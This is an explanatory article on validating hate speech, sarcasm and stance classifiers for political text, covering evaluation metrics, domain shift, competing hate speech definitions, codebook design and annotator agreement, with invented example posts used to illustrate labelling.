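# Validating hate speech, sarcasm and stance classifiers in political text across domains

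## What these classifiers do and what validation means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. A hate speech classifier sorts posts into hateful and not hateful, sometimes with finer labels such as racist or sexist. A sarcasm classifier identifies posts whose literal meaning differs from what the author means. A stance classifier labels a post as for, against or neutral toward a named person, policy or claim, called the stance target. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators, uses TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets with separate tasks for hate speech, irony and stance on abortion.

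A single post can contain hate speech, sarcasm and a political stance. For example, an invented post about asylum policy might read, "Lovely, another boat full of parasites. Thank you, Minister, for this wonderful policy." A hate speech classifier should label it hateful because it calls a group of migrants parasites. A sarcasm classifier should label it sarcastic. A stance classifier with the asylum policy as its target should label it as against, although its literal wording praises the policy. A stance classifier that misses the sarcasm will count the author as a supporter. If "people" replaces "parasites", the sarcasm and stance remain, but the hate label becomes disputable.

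Platforms use such labels to decide whether software removes a post at once or queues it for a human moderator. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was testing tools built on large language models and planning to cut back on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI did half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

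Researchers use the labels to measure opinion and conduct. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, studied more than 17 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. They separated criticism of a political opponent from antagonizing rhetoric, which portrays the opponent as an enemy or attacks the person with contempt. They estimated that about a third of the tweets were antagonizing, including 49% of those from right-leaning accounts and 28% of those from left-leaning ones. Because 17 million tweets are too many to read, these estimates depend on how well a classifier applied the distinction.

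### Fine-tuned classifiers, toxicity services and prompted models

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of one task. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) uses a typical method. It starts with BERTweet, a model trained on roughly 850 million English tweets. The researchers added a final layer with one output for each of three stance labels and continued the training on 736 hand-labelled messages. BERTweet turns a message into a list of 768 numbers, the final layer turns those numbers into a score for each label, and the training adjusts every weight in the model so that the correct label scores higher. The resulting classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same answer every time as long as its weights stay the same. But it learned what counts as "for" or "against" entirely from those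 736 messages.

Commercial toxicity services use a company's model to score texts that users send in. The dominant one has been Perspective, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017 and offered free of charge. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as toxic, often 0.7. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of posts with that score in the user's own collection are toxic. Users could not change the definition of toxicity or inspect how annotators had applied it, and Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). OpenAI's moderation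 endpoint, a possible replacement, has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model without changing its name, so researchers would be in much the same position.

A prompted model is a large language model that works from instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and without further training. The prompt is the codebook, the written definitions and rules that human annotators would follow. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses a prompt with seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition of the category, rules for classifying, the exact wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. Pournaki and Olbrich, who also used prompted models, labelled 1,000 tweets themselves, revised their prompt to bring several open-weight models closer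 to their own labels, and ran the best one over the whole collection. The main advantage of prompting is that researchers can change the category by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new training data. This also makes it easy to label a large collection for a concept that nobody has checked.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a test collection holds 500 hateful posts and 500 others. Each post has a reference label, which is treated as correct and usually comes from people. A classifier flags 80% of the hateful posts and 5% of the others.

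| Reference label | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 400 hits | 100 misses | 500 |
| Not hateful | 25 false alarms | 475 correctly left alone | 500 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of other posts that it flags, 25 of 500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 400 of 425, or 94%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one row of the table, but precision is calculated from a column that mixes hateful and other posts, so only precision depends on the proportion of hateful posts in the collection. Hateful posts are rare on real platforms, so the same classifier has far lower precision there.

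The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.86 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so high recall alone cannot produce a high F1. Even so, a program that flagged every post in this collection would score 0.67, which makes 0.86 less impressive than it may first appear. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. The "not hateful" label has an F1 of 0.88, so the macro-F1 is 0.87.

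All of these numbers are calculated at a fixed threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, and lowering the threshold raises recall, usually at the expense of precision. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is calculated by ranking the posts from highest to lowest score, measuring the precision down to each hateful post, and averaging those values. If five posts are ranked hateful, hateful, other, hateful, other, the precision at the three hateful posts is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is about 0.92. In a large collection, a random ranking would score on average about the share of hateful posts, which is 0.5 in the collection above and close to zero where hate is rare.

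Which number matters depends on how the classifier is used. If a platform automatically removed flagged posts in the worked example, one in every 17 removals would be wrong. If it sent them to moderators instead, the 25 false alarms would only take moderators some time to read, and the 100 misses, which no moderator sees, would be the larger worry. A researcher who reported the flagged share as the share of hate speech would publish 42.5% when the true share is 50%, because the misses outnumber the false alarms.

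Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, compared the different kinds of system on hate speech in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Averaged over places and test collections, Perspective reached an average precision of 44%, the best openly available fine-tuned classifiers 41%, and the better of two prompted models 32%. Both prompted models were small even for 2024. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared 19 newer prompted models with published results for RoBERTa-large, an older language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on each task. The best prompted model still trailed on 9 of the 17 tasks where the comparison was possible. On implicit hate, the prompted model had a macro-F1 score of 0.60 and the fine-tuned one 0.63. On stance, the prompted model led by 0.76 to 0.36. The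 comparison somewhat favors the prompted models, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best of the 19 for each task after seeing the test results. The 19 models cost between 4 cents and $7.90 per thousand texts. Neither approach is more accurate often enough for users to skip testing on their own task.

### Reliability and validity

A high F1 shows that a classifier reproduces a particular set of reference labels. Validation also requires evidence that a label means what its user takes it to mean, for a stated use and in a stated domain. The domain is the source and setting of the texts, meaning their platform, period, topic, country and type of author.

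Meta's recent figures show why the two qualifications matter. The company says that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts can be true, because an average over all languages and rules can improve while hate speech decisions in one language get worse. Meta's statement does not break the average down by language or by rule.

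The evidence has to cover two properties. One is reliability, which is whether the same post would get the same label from another annotator, or from the same system next year. For human annotators, researchers measure it as agreement beyond chance. Software can be unreliable too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers they could cite. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of test sentences with a later version, about 10,000 sentences moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Researchers tracking toxicity in political debate across such an update could have reported a fall in hostility that never happened.

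Validity concerns whether the label is the right one, and a perfectly reliable classifier can still be wrong. A rule that flags every post containing the word "parasite" will always give the same answers, but it will flag a doctor writing about malaria and a reader who objects to calling migrants parasites, and it will miss every attack that doesn't use the word. Nakamura and colleagues see a lasting tension between reliability and validity, because mechanical rules are consistent but drift from the concept, while holistic human judgement stays closer to the concept but is less consistent.

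Researchers have also used Perspective's toxicity score to measure hate speech and political incivility, sometimes without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group and can be politely worded, while a foul-mouthed complaint about a tax bill is toxic but not hateful. When one team compared the scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

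Agreement with a benchmark does not establish that a classifier is valid. Many toxicity benchmarks were labeled with the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good score on them shows that Perspective follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

No instrument measures a concept like hate directly, and Nakamura and colleagues follow the measurement literature in treating validity as evidence that accumulates, with human labels as one source among several. Pournaki and Olbrich's study of German Twitter provides another source. They found the most antagonizing rhetoric in tweets about right-wing extremism (64%) and the least in topics such as gaming and holiday greetings (roughly 15%), which is the order one would expect if the label tracks political hostility. Covid was surprisingly low, at about 30%, so they read the 100 most retweeted Covid tweets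 that the model had placed in neither category. Most reported infection figures or called on people to get vaccinated or wear masks, which explains the low share and makes the label a little more credible.

### When the domain changes

Evidence from one domain applies to another only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. A domain shift is a difference between the texts or labels used to build a classifier and those in the domain where it is used. It can arise in three ways.

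The mix of texts can change between domains while the correct label for any given text stays the same. If *x* is a text and *y* is its correct label, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* given *x*) does not. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, ran Perspective, a classifier built on online comments, on American news that they had labelled by hand for civility, and judged it inadequate. A likely reason is that a television guest can show contempt for an opponent without the swearing common in online comments. Part of the failure may also come from the difference between toxicity, which Perspective measures, and incivility.

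Prevalence, the share of texts that truly belong to the category, can change. In symbols, P(*y*) changes while hateful posts and harmless ones each look the same as before. Among the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled from a single day in September 2022, 1.7% of those from India were hateful, against 0.2% of those from Kenya, and the average over all their samples was 0.7%. Prevalence can also differ between two samples from one country. Over the same four months, Pournaki and Olbrich estimated that 32.5% of German tweets in trending topics were antagonizing, against 18.2% in a random sample of German-language tweets. A change in prevalence alone affects precision and F1 but not recall or the false-positive rate.

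The meaning of the label can also change, so that the same text deserves a different label and P(*y* given *x*) changes. Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin", said of the German party, as an example of a hateful tweet, because their codebook counts attacks on political groups. Under a codebook that covers only attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and gender, the same tweet is offensive but not hateful. The choice matters in Germany, where 66% of the hate speech they found had political targets. Neither codebook is wrong, but a classifier built on one will appear to perform badly when scored against the other.

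The remedy depends on which change has occurred. If prevalence has changed, researchers can estimate the new prevalence and use it to recompute precision. If the texts have changed, they need labelled examples from the new source. If the meaning has changed, the old labels are wrong for the purpose, and adding more of them won't help. In practice these changes occur together. For example, a random sample of tweets contains less hostility than tweets from trending topics, and different conversations.

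In *Text as Data*, a guide to the automated analysis of political texts that predates today's language models, the political scientists Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argued that such methods are no substitute for close reading and that researchers must validate them anew for each problem. They were writing about word lists, topic models and classifiers trained on word counts, but the results of Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the rule still applies to prompted models, which can handle almost any instruction. They tested a "decision model", a relative of the prompted model that picks from a list of labels and states its confidence in the choice. When its stated confidence was at least 90%, it was right 97.5% of the time on figurative language but 38% of the time on empathy in conversations between people supporting one another. Its confidence was that high for 78% of the empathy items. Ibrahim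 and Zaki advise testing every new concept on a small hand-labelled set before trusting the stated confidence.

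## Defining the category before anyone labels

In ordinary speech, "hate" covers anything from a grudge against a football club to a call for murder, which makes the word too loose for annotators to work with. Political scientists often describe the steps from word to label with a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It starts with the background concept, meaning all the meanings people attach to the word. The researcher picks one and writes it down as a definition, called the systematized concept. The definition goes into a codebook with rules for applying it, which an annotator or a model uses to label each text.

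Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, use the scheme to separate errors in applying a codebook from errors caused by gaps in it. Suppose a post calls a party's voters vermin. If the codebook covers attacks on political groups and an annotator marks the post "not hateful", the annotator has misapplied a rule. If the codebook never mentions political groups, an annotator or a language model can only guess. Better annotators or a stronger model will reduce the first kind of error, but fixing the second requires adding the missing rule to the codebook.

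### Competing definitions of hate speech

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research, platform policies, official documents and chatbots. Almost all include a message, a target and some hostile content. Melis and colleagues add the trait for which the message attacks the target, because it separates hate speech from mere offence. The definitions differ mainly over how hostile the content must be and which traits count.

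Legal definitions of hate speech are the narrowest. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Facebook's first written ban on hate speech was much broader, covering "singling out" people by any of nine traits, according to the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023).

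Meta's current *Hateful conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people for their race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. It has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious attacks, such as comparisons to animals or microbes, accusations of violent crime, and slurs. Tier 2 covers insults, targeted swearing and calls for exclusion. The policy protects immigrants and refugees only against Tier 1 attacks.

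Three datasets show how much research definitions of hate speech differ. Waseem and Hovy labelled about 17,000 tweets in 2016 using eleven criteria, including the use of a racial or sexist slur and negative stereotyping of a minority. Davidson and colleagues labelled about 25,000 tweets in 2017. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a targeted group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members, but did not list the traits that define a group. The definition used in HASOC, a 2021 competition in English and Indo-Aryan languages, covers any post that ascribes negative attributes to people because of their group, and includes political opinion and social status among the group traits.

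The table applies the five definitions, read literally, to four invented posts. A trained annotator might dispute several of the answers.

| Post | UN treaty | Meta | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson and colleagues | HASOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "National Party voters are all idiots." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "This fucking train is late again." | No | No | No | No | No |
| "A man on the bus called my son a [racial slur]." | No | No, if the intent is clear | Yes | No | No |
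| "Immigrants are useless." | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the swearing about the train gets the same label everywhere, because it has no human target. The father's report of the slur counts as hate under Waseem and Hovy's list, which has no exception for quotation. Meta allows people to repeat a slur to report or condemn it, and to use one about themselves in an empowering way, but it may remove the post if the intention is unclear. The exception for self-reference is hard to automate because a gay comedian's use of a slur about himself can have the same wording as an attack, and a classifier given only the text has no information about who wrote it.

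Changing one noun in a post about immigrants can change whether it breaks Meta's rules. "Venezuelans are useless" breaks the rule against insults based on national origin, and Tonneau and colleagues give the same sentence as an example of a hateful tweet. "Immigrants are useless" is an equally strong insult, but Meta permits it because Tier 2 does not cover immigrants. "Immigrants are parasites" falls under Tier 1 because it compares people to a lower form of life.

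Definitions of hate speech differ more in political arguments about immigration. HatEval, a 2019 dataset on hate against immigrants and women, treats a text as hateful if it describes an ethnic group as a threat to welfare or a competitor for government resources. An annotator who followed that rule would mark "Immigrants get council flats before our own people" as hateful, whereas Meta explicitly allows criticism of immigration policy. A researcher who used a classifier built on HatEval to measure hate during an immigration debate would therefore count some of one side's ordinary arguments as hate.

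A definition can also change while a classifier is in use. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules, and the law professor Klonick told The Intercept (2025) that drawing lines in moderation "was always a political enterprise". Meta removed its bans on phrases such as "I hate" and "I despise" aimed at a protected group, and on comparing women to household objects. A classifier trained on Meta's decisions from 2024 would still flag both.

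### Whether political affiliation is a protected trait

Most lists of protected traits leave out politics, although political groups drew most of the hate that Tonneau and colleagues found in German tweets. One reason to add it is that "vermin" dehumanises a Green voter as much as a member of a religious minority. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), a study of a classifier that looks up a written policy before it decides, treats voting as an important part of identity and notes that political belief is gaining protection in some settings. Its test set includes 460 cases about Trump voters, as well as cases about homeless people and furries, a subculture built around animal characters.

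Melis and colleagues object more generally that a definition based on "protected groups" depends on a second definition, which varies with culture and law. They prefer to describe hate speech as an attack motivated by inherent characteristics that people attribute to a group. This avoids a list of protected groups, but it doesn't settle whether attacks on voters count as hate speech, because someone still has to decide whether a political allegiance is "inherent". Their optional exception for attacks on a person's ideas or opinions suggests that it often isn't.

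Contempt for opponents is a normal part of democratic argument, and whoever decides which contempt is hateful may have a stake in the result. These are better reasons to leave political affiliation off a list of protected characteristics than the usual one, that people choose their party. People also adopt and leave religions, and nearly every list includes religion. Tonneau and colleagues, who do include politics, warn that moderators who fail to separate hate from criticism will face accusations of bias, and that governments can misuse hate speech laws to censor opponents.

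Whether hate speech should include attacks on political groups depends on what the label is for. A platform that deletes posts has good reason to exclude such attacks or count only the gravest. A researcher measuring hostility in an election would miss much of it under that definition. Recording the attack and its target separately serves both. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators record the target of every hateful tweet, so anyone who prefers the narrower definition can drop the political ones and recompute the results. A dataset built on the narrower definition can't be broadened without rereading the posts, because it doesn't record which "offensive" posts attacked a party's voters.

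In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) take this separation further. Their language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, each in isolation, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises, calls for exclusion, or quotes hateful words without endorsing them. A small decision tree, rather than the language model, then decides whether the post is hate speech, having learned which combinations of answers are labelled as hate in a particular dataset. When the definition changes, the researcher can retrain the tree and keep the answers, as long as the questions still cover the new definition.

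### Sexism and racism

Much sexism is friendly in tone, so hostility is a poor guide to it. The psychologists Glick and Fiske distinguished hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. Other researchers use "modern sexism" for attitudes such as denying that discrimination continues or resenting special favours for women.

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) built a codebook from the survey questions that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. They collected 764 statements, 536 of them sexist, and defined four kinds of sexist content: expectations about how men and women should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality together with rejection of feminism. They added a separate category for sexist phrasing, because a man who answers a woman with "Stupid bitch" has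 used sexist language without stating an opinion about women in general.

Five crowdworkers judged whether each statement was sexist, and their majority verdict matched the survey scales on 743 of the 764 statements. Most of the 21 mismatches involved benevolent sexism or sexism against men, which a codebook most needs to spell out. When crowdworkers sorted 91 of the sexist statements into the four categories, they matched the researchers on almost all the statements about behaviour and stereotypes. They matched on only 43% of the statements endorsing inequality and 53% of those denying it, though these groups were small, with 7 and 15 statements. The team also used the codebook to measure how well existing classifiers covered the wider concept, and found that they relied on a narrow set of verbal markers.

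For the SemEval-2023 competition on explainable sexism detection, the organisers defined sexism as abuse or negative sentiment directed at women because of their gender, which leaves out sexism against men. Competing systems had to identify sexist posts from Reddit and Gab, assign each to one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity or prejudiced discussion), and then assign it to one of eleven finer categories, which serves as the explanation.

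Subtle categories of sexism can overlap with political positions. The codebook of Samory and colleagues classifies "Women in this country no longer face discrimination" as sexist because it denies inequality, and conservatives hold this view more often than progressives. If a study using this codebook found more sexism among conservatives, part of the difference would come from the codebook's definition. Reporting each kind of sexism separately lets readers see how large that part is.

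Racism can likewise be open or implied. Melis and colleagues define implicit hate as a message that leaves the target, the hostile content or the attacked trait unstated. They give the example of a post claiming that affirmative action produces second-rate doctors, which contains no slur and leaves the reader to infer the race. A useful test for annotators is whether a post makes sense without assuming that the group is inferior. "Universities should admit students by grades alone" makes sense without that assumption, but the claim about doctors does not.

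### Why datasets with the same label cannot simply be merged

Labelled data is expensive, so researchers may want to pool datasets that share a "hate speech" label. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, tested whether such labels match across six datasets. They represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, averaged the lists over each message and then over each category, and compared the category averages. The hate speech category in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was close to HatEval's but further from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" category was more similar to general toxicity in Wikipedia comments than to the "misogyny" category of another Twitter dataset.

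This evidence is only suggestive, because the averages reflect the topics and search terms behind each dataset as well as its definition. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most uniform category, and Fortuna and colleagues read this as a sign of a clear definition. But Fortuna and colleagues also cite a finding that hate speech datasets draw on few authors, and tweets from a few people repeating themselves would look equally uniform.

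The datasets also differ in how their labels relate to one another. In Davidson and colleagues' data, a tweet can be labelled hateful or offensive but not both. In the Wikipedia data, a comment can carry several labels, and 317 comments are labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", even though "obscene" is supposed to be a kind of "toxic". Pooling these datasets means training a classifier on contradictory labels. "National Party voters are all idiots" would be labelled hateful in the HASOC portion but not in Waseem and Hovy's, so the classifier could at best learn which portion a post resembles.

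Sometimes nobody outside the original team can check a dataset's definition. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of moderation models, reports that the annotation instructions for HateXplain, a popular dataset, are unpublished, and its definition is a paraphrase of the one by Davidson and colleagues. Before merging datasets, it is safest to relabel a sample from each under a single codebook and keep only those whose original labels agree with the new ones. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez found in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) that prompted models given the wrong definition change their labels without becoming less confident, so a mismatch is hard to detect from model confidence.

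### What a codebook needs

Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition. The simplest is the bare label, as in "Is this a protest?" A dictionary entry is more explicit but has to suit every use. Most social science needs a stipulative definition, which a researcher writes for one study. Human annotators used to force researchers to write one by asking questions such as whether strikes count. A prompted model returns a plausible label without that clarification. Halterman and Keith criticise several studies that gave models little more than a label, including an earlier one of their own about police inaction.

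A comparison of four published codebooks shows that they define "protest" differently. ACLED, a dataset of political violence and protest, requires at least three people demonstrating in person without engaging in violence. Violence against the protesters does not disqualify an event. Strikes without a demonstration, parliamentary walkouts and hunger strikes do not count. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes online protests and violent ones. CAMEO, a coding scheme for news events, treats riots as a subclass of protest. A definition that includes riots is unsuitable for a study of whether peaceful protest wins votes.

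Leaving a rule out of a codebook can reverse a study's conclusion. Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 cases in which a peaceful protest raised an outcome, such as the opposition's vote share, by 1 unit and a violent event lowered it by 5. A complete codebook excluded violence from the protest category. An incomplete one didn't mention it, so the simulated experts and the simulated model both counted violent events as protests. In their settings, about 14% of cases are peaceful protests and 5% are violent events, so the average effect of events labeled "protest" is (0.14 × 1 − 0.05 × 5) ÷ 0.19, or roughly −0.6. A study using these labels would conclude that protest hurts the opposition, although peaceful protest helps it. Making the model more accurate did not remove the error, and neither did correcting its labels against the experts', because the experts had used the same incomplete codebook.

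A codebook therefore needs a definition, rules for what to include, rules for what to exclude, and decisions on hard cases. A short specimen for the disputed category of political hate, written for a study of hostility in election campaigns, might read:

- Label: hateful toward a political group.
- Definition: the post attacks people for belonging to, voting for or sympathising with a party, movement or ideology. It likens them to animals, vermin or disease, wishes them death or injury, or calls for them to lose their rights.
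- Include: attacks on one person as a member of the group, and sarcastic attacks whose meaning is clear from the post itself.
- Exclude: criticism of a party, policy or ideology, however harsh; attacks on politicians for their own conduct; insults about intelligence or honesty, which belong under "uncivil"; hateful words that the author quotes in order to report or condemn them.
- Hard cases: "Greens are vermin" is hateful. "The Green Party is a cancer" is not, because it attacks an organisation. "National Party voters are all idiots" is uncivil. If a post attacks people for both their party and their religion, record both targets. If a reply makes no sense without the post it answers, mark it "cannot tell".

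Another team could reasonably label "idiots" as hateful, as the HASOC definition does. It would then be measuring a broader kind of hostility and should expect higher counts.

Halterman and Keith propose two checks on whether a codebook is complete enough. It should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working separately, with only the codebook, should agree almost perfectly. Adding rules makes a codebook longer, however, and language models handle long instructions less reliably. Both checks also assume that a complete codebook settles the label of every text. A rule can settle whether "idiots" counts as dehumanising, but not whether a joke about a party's voters demeans them when careful readers interpret it differently.

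## Annotators and their disagreements

Researchers usually ask several people to label each post and take the majority's answer as the reference label. This loses little information when the annotators mostly agree. But annotators often disagree about hate speech and sexism, and a classifier that gives the same label as the outvoted annotator is then marked wrong. Whether that is fair depends on why the annotators disagreed.

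### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 1,000 posts as hateful, and 5 of those posts are the same. Their raw agreement is 99%, although they agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as hateful.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
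|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agreed on 990 of the 1,000 posts, or 99%. But of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as hateful, both marked only 5. If each had marked the same number of posts but none in common, they would still have agreed on 98%, because both left almost every post unmarked.

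Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If two annotators each mark 1% of posts as hateful and agree on 99% of posts, their observed agreement is 0.99. Marking posts at random at the same rate, they would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.495. If each annotator had marked half the posts and they had still agreed on 99%, kappa would be 0.98. Kappa depends on the mix of posts as well as on the annotators, so a value from a collection rich in hateful posts may not hold where they are rare.

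Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is what would result from assigning the same labels at random. In the example, 20 of the 2,000 labels are "hateful", so two labels drawn at random would differ 1.98% of the time. Observed disagreement is 1%, so alpha is 1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.0198), again about 0.495. Alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it works with any number of annotators, with posts that some annotators skipped, and with ordered scales, on which ratings of 1 and 5 are further apart than 1 and 2.

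These values can be low for sexism, for example. Six people judged each of the 3,984 memes in the training data for EXIST 2025, a competition on detecting sexism. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist, about 0.19 for whether it endorsed or condemned sexism, and 0.10 for the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence.

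*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, points out that kappa and alpha do not separate ambiguity in the texts from unreliability in the annotators, so a low value could come from either. Annotators who share a prejudice will agree with one another, so a high value does not prove that the labels are right.

### Why annotators disagree

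Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Abercrombie and colleagues, whose work Xu and Jurgens cite, found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If three annotators hold the same view but each independently mislabels 10% of posts, they will disagree on 27% of posts. Researchers can measure carelessness by showing annotators some posts twice.

Unclear rules also produce disagreement, and it looks the same in the data. Three annotators of Dutch social media comments reached an average kappa of 0.54 on whether a comment was racist. *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media* (2016) attributes much of the disagreement to one annotator who, unlike the other two, consistently marked overt ideological statements about immigration as racist. One of the disputed comments translates as "No EU and no UN. Worthless and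 against our people." A codebook rule on whether nationalist slogans count as racism would probably have removed most of this disagreement. The dataset would then have had noticeably more or fewer comments labeled racist, depending on the rule.

Short posts often lack context. "Send them all home" may be about asylum seekers or a football team that has just lost, and an annotator who sees only those four words has to guess. Showing annotators the post it replies to usually makes the meaning clear.

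When annotators are careful, the rules are clear and the context is visible, the disagreement that remains comes from values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then to answer questionnaires about their attitudes and identity. Five of the posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were anti-Black but contained no swearing. On these posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower racism ratings (correlation −0.57), as did people who valued the freedom to say offensive things (−0.47) and people who leaned conservative (−0.44). Those who believed that hate speech does harm gave higher ratings (0.53).

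Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The correlation with racist beliefs arises partly because the scale overlaps in content with one of the five posts. The scale covers denial of racial inequality, and the post plays down anti-Black racism, so people who share the post's opinion are unlikely to call it racist. The result is still relevant to labelling, because a project that recruits many such people will end up with a dataset in which posts like this one are labelled harmless.

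To imitate an ordinary labelling project, Sap and colleagues then collected ratings of 571 posts from 173 people. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more racist. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

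Other studies of racist language also find that annotators' identity affects their labels, though unevenly. In a 2021 study, Larimore and colleagues collected labels for 5,188 tweets from 291 annotators and found that white and non-white annotators differed significantly on tweets about certain racially charged topics. A Harvard study, described in PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, found that people of different races tended to agree that more aggressive tweets were more racist, while individual characteristics explained part of the disagreement. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a demographic group predicts what a particular member will think. A few questions about attitudes are therefore worth adding to the usual ones about age, gender and race. Asking one question per attitude, as Sap and colleagues did in their larger collection of posts, takes little time.

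### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset creators should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own views. Annotators give their opinion in descriptive labelling, while in prescriptive labelling they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. To test the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

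| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The opinion group reached 73.9% agreement, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. Annotators given a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in the posts they disagreed about. A researcher who provides a one-paragraph definition may believe that annotators applied it when they mostly relied on their own views.

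*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that annotators of German hate speech have disagreed a lot even with detailed guidelines. It also notes that labelling gets harder when annotators must separate hostility toward a group from criticism of a policy, as they usually must in political text.

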